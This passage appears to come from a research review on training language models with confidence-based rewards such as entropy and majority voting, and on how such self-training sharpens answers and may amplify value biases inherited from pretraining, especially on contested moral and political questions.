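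How a model failed depended on the reward. With sequence probability, its answers became shorter and shorter. With token entropy and average log-probability, it filled its answers with repetitive text, in which every next token is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting led to a more gradual decline. A developer who trained a model on moral questions would quickly notice very short or repetitive replies. A gradual drift towards one verdict would be much harder to spot, because the reward would look normal and there would be no accuracy score to show the decline.

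He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem, but their results include exceptions. Self-certainty was stable regardless of the number of samples, though it improved accuracy very little, and a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on worked solutions did not collapse during the run. These runs may have been too short for collapse to appear.

Zhang and colleagues found an even earlier decline. They trained several Qwen base models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three confidence rewards, and accuracy generally peaked before step 20. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they also counted how many MATH500 problems it solved with and without the required answer format:

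| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that requires the right format would show a gain of 28 problems by step 20, but in this run all of that gain came from formatting. The model actually solved two fewer problems than before, and by step 40 it solved 30 fewer. (The paper reports 235 correct answers at step 40, but its separate counts add up to 261 correct and 235 wrong, so the two totals appear to be swapped.)

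Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to a drop in words such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words tend to appear where many continuations are possible, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 steps. The model then settled on its first idea more often, even when that idea was wrong. Replies to a question such as euthanasia might likewise lose the words that introduce an objection or the other side's case, but nobody has measured this.

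Some models did not decline. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already seen a lot of mathematics, kept improving throughout. Assistant models gained very little, which Zhang et al. attribute to the models' low initial entropy. They tested this by mixing the weights of a base model with those of its assistant version, and only the mixtures with high initial entropy improved. He et al. doubt that entropy is the cause. In their runs, base models had higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible, since a model can have more to gain at first and still collapse sooner.

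The clearest evidence of sharpening comes from training on one problem at a time. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using average log-probability as the reward, and then checked the answer it gives when it always picks the most likely token. In 22 cases, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. That sample's answer can differ from the one the model gives by default.

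### Predicting when a model will collapse

He and colleagues use the timing of collapse to choose base models for reinforcement learning. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of samples that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. When it is near zero, nearly all of the model's samples for a question give the same answer, and that answer is almost always wrong.

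Seven models from three families, trained with settings that speed up collapse, collapsed between step 14 and step 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key, and measuring when a model collapses used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The sample is small, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Within this range, larger models did not always last longer, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

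He et al. present the Model Collapse Step as a measure that needs no answer key. Training doesn't require a key, but computing reward accuracy does. Contested questions have no agreed key, so a developer could see only that the model's answers had all become the same.

### Small datasets and unseen problems

Sharpening can leave a model's general ability intact when the training set is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Accuracy on other benchmarks remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but training collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The researchers attribute the difference to small training sets changing the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's distribution had moved about half as far from its starting point as it had with 512.

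This may explain the good results in several earlier papers, which trained models on small benchmarks. But training can collapse on small datasets too. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports training five assistant models on the test questions of six benchmarks, most of them small. The entropy-based method RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including two on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The majority-vote method TTRL collapsed in three.

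Even wrong answers can be useful for training. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced these wrong answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition benchmark went up. In a related test, they trained on single problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and the model learned to solve two problems it had never trained on. However, these two were favourable cases, because they had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, where the highest-reward sample was usually correct.

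Two likely sources of the gains are better formatting, given what Zhang and colleagues found, and a general shift towards more probable reasoning. The content of the wrong answers can't be a source. Training on moral questions could also improve formatting and shift the model towards more probable reasoning, but neither change would make its views more accurate or representative.

In the stable run on 32 random problems, the model's answers to those problems still became nearly unanimous. He et al. call the run safe because accuracy elsewhere didn't suffer. But if the 32 questions were about abortion, immigration and other contested subjects, the loss of disagreement among the answers would be the main problem, and keeping the dataset small would not prevent it.

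### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A vote can go wrong for two reasons. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sampled answers may happen to favour a less probable one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the winner of a vote among $m$ samples differs from the most probable answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

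$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

If the most probable answer is right, $U$ equals $V$, and only bad luck can make the vote wrong. If it is wrong, $U$ equals $1 - V$, and only luck can make the vote right. The paper also gives an upper limit for $V$, where $\rho$ is the probability that a single sample is correct:

$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big)$$

The limit shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. For a model that says Yes 60% of the time, the exact probabilities are easy to work out:

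| Samples in the vote | Vote is wrong if Yes is right | Vote is wrong if No is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 71% |
| 31 | 13% | 87% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Taking more samples removes the noise but leaves the model's preference in place. When that preference is wrong, a larger vote makes the error almost certain. This fits He and colleagues' finding that models collapse sooner with more samples. A large majority looks equally convincing whether the preference is right or wrong. The paper concludes that without outside supervision there is generally no way to identify a wrong majority, so its proposed training method deals only with the noise.

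This analysis requires deciding what "right" means on a contested question. Neither column helps someone who wants the model to match the public's 40%, because neither label describes public opinion.

### An early race between close answers

The theorem by He and colleagues assumes that one answer wins every vote. This assumption can fail when two answers start out almost equally common. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely the initially less common answer is to take over. At first, chance decides most votes, and each vote moves the model slightly towards the winning answer. Once one answer has a clear lead, further votes widen it and the model settles on that answer.

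For two answers with starting probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$P\!\left(Y > \frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

$Y$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, $\eta$ is now the effective size of each update, and $\sigma$ measures the noise from the votes. With eight samples per vote, $\sigma$ is about 0.49. The median $\eta$ in Hwang and colleagues' main setting was 0.1. At these values, a model that starts at 52% Yes and 48% No ends up at No about 30% of the time, and one that starts at 60% Yes and 40% No does so less than 1% of the time. A single vote among seven samples from the 60% model would go to No 29% of the time, but each vote moves the model so little that the noise mostly averages out.

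This could matter for value-laden tasks, where a model may well be almost evenly split between answers. Two developers could train the same model in the same way and get opposite verdicts, each with near-total confidence, because of a few random draws at the start of training.

Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on three assistant models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and had ten options each. The model answered with a single letter, and a question counted as locked in when one letter reached 95% probability. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer later overtook the locked-in one on any of them.

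Hwang and colleagues also simulated the training runs before carrying them out. The simulations were better at predicting whether the initial leader would win than a standard statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, with Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower. However, calibration varied between models, and the researchers do not claim that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Their theory also does not cover free-form answers, long reasoning or penalties for moving away from a reference model.

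A network's answers share parameters, and the simulations had to account for this. An update that makes one answer less likely also changes the others, and it can lower the probability of one of the two leading answers more than the other's. Training on several questions at once has a similar effect. When the models trained on sets of 64 questions, the answer that was most likely at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. Training on a batch of contested questions could therefore reverse the model's answer to one of them through its answers to the rest.

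Shared parameters may also explain how TTRL can outperform a model's initial majority answers, which the theorem can't account for. He et al. measured the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. A majority vote among 1,024 samples from the original model was right on 50.8% of the problems, but after training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. Accuracy could not have exceeded 50.8% if the original majority answer had stayed the same on every problem, so training must have changed some of these answers, mostly for the better. In mathematics, learning a method on one problem can help with another. It is less clear what would lead a model to better answers across a set of moral questions, or how anyone would recognise the improvement.

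### What carries over to questions of value

Sharpening should work in the same direction on any question with short answers that software can extract and count. A vote between Yes and No produces the same rewards whether the question is about geometry or euthanasia. For essays, the result would also depend on how the software groups replies by meaning. The timing is much less certain, because the figures of 20 steps and 1,000 steps come from small models on mathematics, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers on survey questions.

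The early gains in accuracy are the least likely to carry over to value-laden tasks. They depend partly on formatting and partly on a link between confidence and correctness, which researchers have shown for some kinds of mathematics but not for values.

Whether sharpening harms a model depends on how its answers are judged. If moral questions have best-supported answers, a fully sharpened model is calibrated only if it is right on nearly every training question, because it gives its preferred answer to each with nearly 100% confidence. A model that was justifiably uncertain about euthanasia would become nearly certain without learning anything new about the subject.

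If the model's answers should match the spread of opinion in a population, full sharpening is wrong on every question that divides the population, even when the model favours the more popular answer. Sharpening could help when the model is asked for a named perspective that has a definite verdict, such as a strict religious rule, if the model's most common answer was already correct for that perspective.

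Overton pluralism, in which a reply includes every reasonable view, depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. If the model can answer freely and most of its replies set out both sides, training on the majority vote will reinforce those replies, provided the vote counts them as one answer. If the prompt allows only Yes or No, the model can't give a balanced reply, and training will strengthen whichever answer was already more common.

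## Which value biases come from pretraining, and does self-training amplify them?

Training on confidence strengthens the answers a model already prefers, so its effect on a value-laden task depends on those initial preferences. Experiments on reward models suggest that some of these preferences come from pretraining and can persist through extensive training on human judgements. Developers use reward models in post-training to score a language model's answers. They usually make one by taking a language model, replacing its text output with a single score, and training it to give a higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred.

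A reward model learns from human judgements and is separate from the model it scores, so its score isn't a confidence signal. But if training on human judgements doesn't remove a base model's leanings, there is little reason to expect training without such judgements to do so.

### Values that reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten highly ranked open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The other covers authority, care,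 fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The paper compared how highly each model ranked the words in each category.

When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When prompted for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since communion words were still more common at the top of their own lists.

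The results for the other dictionary are harder to interpret. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when asked for the worst thing, so these rankings can't simply measure what a model values.

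To find the source of the difference between agency and communion, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave them. The same pattern appeared in both the assistant versions and the base models, which had not been trained on human preferences. This is good evidence that the difference begins in pretraining, though it doesn't show whether the cause is the text, how developers filtered it, or something else about pretraining.

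They also compared larger models by using the formula for the best possible trained model in reverse. Normally the formula takes a reference model and a reward and gives the trained model. With any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, it can instead give the reward that would turn the first into the second, where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

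The ratio can be enormous for words that neither model would ever say. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, here written $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.63, while one with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-8}$ scores almost zero despite its far larger ratio. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistant models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

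### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same human preferences for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

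In a second dataset, increasing the training data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it. A reward model made from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Two reward models from other developers, one made from Llama and one from Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, those developers' method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the model's leanings.

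Christian and colleagues note that Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2026 paper. The value differences between base models shrank during training on human feedback but did not disappear.

These experiments compare models with one another, so they can't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to the values of any population. One-word answers also leave out most of what people mean by a moral view.

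Reward models can also have social stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found biased patterns on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model answers from a stereotype, and on StereoSet, which includes stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a text. Most of the reward models preferred each version about half the time, but one consistently preferred the stereotyped version for every demographic group. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns that averages can hide such preferences. Leading reward models favoured the anti-stereotyped text for race and religion but the stereotyped text for gender and profession, so the average was near zero. An experiment that reported only the average before and after self-training could miss growth in both biases.

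### Confidence in "male" and "female"

A model's confidence can become uneven during pretraining. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tracked Pythia, a family of open research models, during pretraining. Each test sentence mentioned a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one, with a pronoun that clearly referred to one of them. The model had to say whether a given person was male, female or of unspecified gender, so every question had a correct answer. The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities were from complete confidence in that answer.

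For about the first 80,000 training steps, Pythia-6.9B did about equally well when the correct answer was "male" and when it was "female". After that, it became more accurate and more confident on "male", and the gap on the study's measure grew from 0.05 to 0.73. Stopping at 80,000 steps would have avoided most of this gap but lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. When the sentence didn't specify a person's gender, Pythia-6.9B also put more probability on a gendered answer, especially "male", than the much smaller Pythia-160M did.

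The unspecified cases are the most worrying for self-training. If the model most often answers "male" when the correct answer is "not specified", a majority-vote reward would reinforce that assumption. Patel and colleagues did not test this, and their results cover only binary gender and one family of models.

Some biases may not come from the training text. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models often exaggerate biases in their data and also develop new ones. Its examples include a preference for text written by language models and biases towards social groups invented for the experiment. Finding a bias in a finished assistant therefore doesn't show that pretraining caused it.

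### How post-training changes a mix of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions that models saw in post-training. They selected questions from a US opinion survey where the majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The answers came from survey data rather than from the models, so this was not self-training.

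All models first learned to imitate the examples through supervised fine-tuning. Some were then trained further with GRPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

On questions that the training data covered, every combination of methods amplified the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the trained model gave it on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either group. Scoring only a model's most likely answer can exaggerate the imbalance, because a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would still choose the 70% answer every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the model's full distribution over answers. Amplification was much weaker when models reasoned before answering.

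Training that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. GRPO sharpens a model under a majority-vote reward, which the less common view never earns. Here, though, a reply earned a reward for matching the survey answer in the example, so the less common view could still earn one.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo existing preferences. They started with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought all of them back to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even split. For some of the models, methods that included GRPO could not restore an even split with any mix of data.

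Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from GRPO when most samples give the same answer. If so, confidence training could both strengthen a bias and make it harder to correct. Once nearly every sample is a Yes, a later round of GRPO with better labels would have few No answers to reward.

Models that had favoured Republicans both before and after the last stage were also harder to change in other ways. One intervention, applied while the models were answering, flipped only 2% of their answers, compared with 58% for models that had been neutral at both stages. In a separate test, smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones acquired the larger models' preferences, even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

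### Majority voting on harmful requests

A direct test of amplification would measure the same value bias in a model before and after training it on a confidence reward. A limited search found one such experiment, which measured harmful answers. It found none that measured stereotypes or political opinions in a model trained on entropy, self-certainty or its ratings of its own answers.

Mathematical results on sharpening suggest that self-training would amplify value biases, but only by analogy, because researchers tested them on questions with an answer key. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* implies that adding votes would not remove a stereotype on questions with two possible answers. If a model's most common answer relied on a stereotype for 30% of the questions, about 30% of the labels from a large vote would too.

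Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested amplification directly in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They used TTRL, the majority-vote method, to train five assistant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training set combined competition mathematics problems with 60% as many jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get harmful answers out of a model. Each prompt got 64 votes, and there was no penalty for moving away from the original model. Another model, LlamaGuard3-8B, classified the answers to a separate set of jailbreak prompts as harmful or not. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after training with each of three collections of prompts.

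| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is already dominant, whether refusing or complying. Their conclusion fits the 12 cases in which fewer than half of the answers were harmful at the start. The share of harmful answers fell in 11 and stayed at 1% in the other. But their conclusion fits only one of the three cases in which most answers were harmful at the start. Of the remaining two, the share fell slightly in one and to zero in the other.

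The exceptions may have arisen because the software used only the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why safe behaviour grew more than harmful behaviour. Refusals could also win when most answers are harmful, if the harmful votes are split among different endings. Similarly, on a contested political question, the side with more standard phrasing could win even if the model took the other side more often.

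As a control, Khattar and colleagues trained the same models on mathematics alone. Fourteen of the 15 rates changed by six points or less, which suggests that the jailbreak prompts caused most of the large changes in the table. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%, a larger drop than when the training data included jailbreak prompts. Starting rates also varied between experiments, so the smaller changes may be noise. For example, Llama 3.2 1B began at 20% on WildJailbreak in the control and 6% in the main experiment.

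Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from models getting worse at answering anything. After training on mathematics alone, Llama 3.2 1B solved 10.8% of the competition problems. With WildJailbreak prompts added to the training data, it solved 1.2% and often repeated a stock sentence that gave the answer as 0.

Adding 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreak prompts had the opposite effect on safety, raising the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k by 2 to 16 points in all five models. Khattar and colleagues think the training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. When they put a jailbreak prompt and a mathematics problem in the same question, Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%. The vote was on the mathematical answer, but the reward applied to the whole reply, including any response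 to the jailbreak prompt.

So majority voting can change morally important behaviour, including on prompts outside the training set. But responding to harmful requests is an unusual value-laden task, because developers broadly agree that a model should refuse them. We can't tell from the experiment how fast a model's views on abortion or immigration would change.

TTRL counts samples that a model produces separately. If several models discuss a question first, their agreement may partly reflect stereotypes that spread in the conversation. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this without any training. On BBQ, a single GPT-4.1-mini that had been given a social identity avoided stereotyped answers 86.4% of the time. Four copies representing groups in conflict did so 84.3% of the time when they cooperated and 26.7% when they competed. Without assigned identities,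 cooperation made no difference. A group counted as avoiding stereotypes only if all four final answers did, so some of the drop may reflect the larger number of answers.

### Training on a model's own text

Studies of other kinds of self-training provide indirect evidence, since they measure values but don't use a confidence reward. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) mostly found no amplification. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

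With supervised fine-tuning on chat replies, traits usually stayed the same or faded. Superstitious optimism grew in one setting with 24 initial examples but faded with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated that run ten times with new random seeds, and the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. When they trained base models on free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth usually came with a loss of coherence, and in one case the replies became almost all emojis.

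DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one. When training continued from the latest model's weights, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew in many settings, often while the replies stayed coherent. When each cycle started again from the original weights, this growth mostly disappeared.

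Confidence training also continues from the latest weights, so the DPO result seems more relevant to it than the null result. The comparison isn't exact, because these DPO pairs explicitly reward the model for differing from its original version. By one measure, the model also spread its probability more widely at first as the traits grew, whereas sharpening narrows the distribution from the start.

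Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that self-training amplified bias without DPO. They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated the process five times. In the main version, each new biography continued from the first 30 tokens of a human one. To test for bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and averaged the squared differences.

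Training on human biographies raised this gap score from 10.32 to 13.18, so human text alone can widen the gap. Five rounds of training on the model's own text then raised it to 19.38. These later changes followed existing stereotypes, as the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. The score still rose to 17.92 when each round started from a fresh model.

Proskurina and colleagues' results are more mixed than the consistent amplification they describe. When the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead of an opening passage, the gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round and fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. On CrowS-Pairs, a separate stereotype test, the main version preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.8% of the time before the synthetic rounds and 55.6% after them. Another gender-bias score doubled. The main version's accuracy on a general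 knowledge test also fell from 42% to 32%, so bias grew in the later rounds alongside a general decline. The first round is clearer evidence of amplification because the gap rose to 15.84 while accuracy on that test hardly changed.

There is less evidence on political views. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2, a much older model, became more politically biased after repeated training on political documents it had written. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training models on their own outputs could improve fluency but increased their preference for their own writing. A model that grades its own answers during training could therefore increasingly favour the style it produces.

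The origin of a bias may help explain why Roe and Proskurina reached different results. Roe and colleagues had added their traits through a small amount of training, so restarting from the original model removed everything except what the synthetic text carried over. The gender stereotypes in Proskurina's experiment were partly present before the researchers trained the model, so a fresh copy still has them, and training on the synthetic text can then add to them. Restarting from the original weights might therefore stop a bias from building up over many rounds, but it would not remove one that came from pretraining.

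## Does confidence mean anything where people disagree?

Confidence training would do less harm on contested questions if models were already unsure about them. A developer could then leave out every question where the model's sampled answers disagreed. This works only if the model's uncertainty reflects human disagreement, and confidence can reflect several other things.

High confidence could mean that the model will repeat its answer, that most people hold it, or that evidence and argument support it well. Suppose that in 95 of 100 samples, a model says Yes to closing the city centre to cars. In the earlier survey, 40% of the public said Yes. Suppose a careful reader of the traffic studies and the arguments about fairness would be undecided, at 50%. The 95% is a good forecast of the model's next reply, but it is 55 points too high as an estimate of public support and 45 points too high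 as a degree of belief.

Agreement among samples measures, by definition, how consistently a model gives the same answer. Any link between that consistency and whether the answer is popular or backed by good reasons has to come from the model's training, and researchers have to test for it.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated against majority labels without reflecting how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives the majority label with 100% confidence and so has no calibration error, even though 40% of the annotators chose the other label.

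### School mathematics mixed with politics

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence can separate questions that have an answer from questions that don't. They mixed right and wrong solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They had GPT-4o mini adapt the political claims so that none was objectively right or wrong.

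Each method gave every claim a truth score. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, wrong solutions very low, and political claims somewhere in the middle.

Some methods used prompts and took the score from the probabilities of a positive and a negative next word, such as "True" and "False". Others used probes, which are linear formulas that compute a score from the numbers inside the network. The unsupervised methods, which used no labels, included contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe to give opposite and confident scores to a claim marked true and the same claim marked false, so it optimises for confidence but adjusts only the probe. Easy-to-hard methods used labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the result would carry over to the harder one.

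All of these methods use scores from Llama 3.1 models without post-training. Canavan and colleagues did not train any model on a confidence reward, so their results are evidence about the signal such training would use but don't show what the training would do.

They measured success by relative confidence. If $G$ is the set of scores for the mathematics, $P$ the set for the political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages, then

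$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The bottom line is the variance of a pool that draws equally from both sets, and the top line is the part that comes from differences among the mathematics scores. If the two sets have identical distributions, their variances are equal and the last term is zero, so the result is 50%. It approaches 100% as the political scores gather around the average mathematics score. Suppose half of the mathematics scores are +2 and half are −2:

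| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 80% |
| All 0 | 100% |
| All −4 | 33% |

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked correct mathematics solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

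A method can also get a low figure by giving all political claims similar scores that are far from its scores for the mathematics, as the last row of the table shows. CCS failed in roughly this way because it separated the claims by dataset. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of datasets is unrealistic and makes this easy to do. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels examples over several rounds and sees its earlier labels in the prompt, is a clearer case of overconfidence. It did well on the mathematics but gave political claims similarly extreme scores. It is also the closest of these methods to self-training, since the model learns from its own labels, although its weights don't change.

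A probe trained with labels did much better. Canavan and colleagues gave it the right answers for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. The network's internal numbers therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two kinds of claim. However, the probe may only have learned to recognise political text, which would not help with a factual claim about politics or a moral claim in another field.

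### Confident answers to a different question

A second experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's outputs matched the stance labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the outputs still matched the stance labels better for every method except ensembles that combined many probes, each based on a major pattern of variation in the network's internal numbers.

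Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model than truth, and that these methods pick up whichever feature is most salient. Similarly, they found that when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, most methods followed the labels for toxicity at least as closely as the labels for sexual explicitness. In mathematics, adding a line in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution had much less effect.

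So a model can be confident about something other than the question in the prompt. A high score for "factually correct" might mostly indicate that a statement sounds left-wing, or right-wing. Rewarding confidence would then probably strengthen the link between a statement's politics and the model's answer. The results for the unsupervised probes are, if anything, too favourable, because Canavan and colleagues used the true labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". A developer without an answer key couldn't do that.

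### Hesitation over moral dilemmas

Models also appear to be less certain when a moral question is hard. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. A clear scenario might ask whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and an ambiguous one whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each model answered each question several times in six forms, which varied the wording and the order of the actions. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and split their answers between the two actions in ambiguous ones.

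The contrast between clear and ambiguous scenarios gives some support for using uncertainty as a warning, but it has weaknesses. Scherrer and colleagues designed the ambiguous scenarios so that both actions would look unfavourable, and no survey measured how people divided over them. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they recorded a probability of 50%, which makes refusal look like indecision. Some of the smallest models were also uncertain in clear scenarios, partly because their answers changed with the wording.

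Seven models had clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, with an average split of about 80 to 20. They included GPT-4 and two early Claude models, which also agreed closely with one another and with a Google model. All four preferred to refuse the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the models these leanings. But the models also differed in size and data, and preference training can't be the whole explanation because one of the seven, Google's open Flan-T5-XL, had been fine-tuned only on academic tasks.

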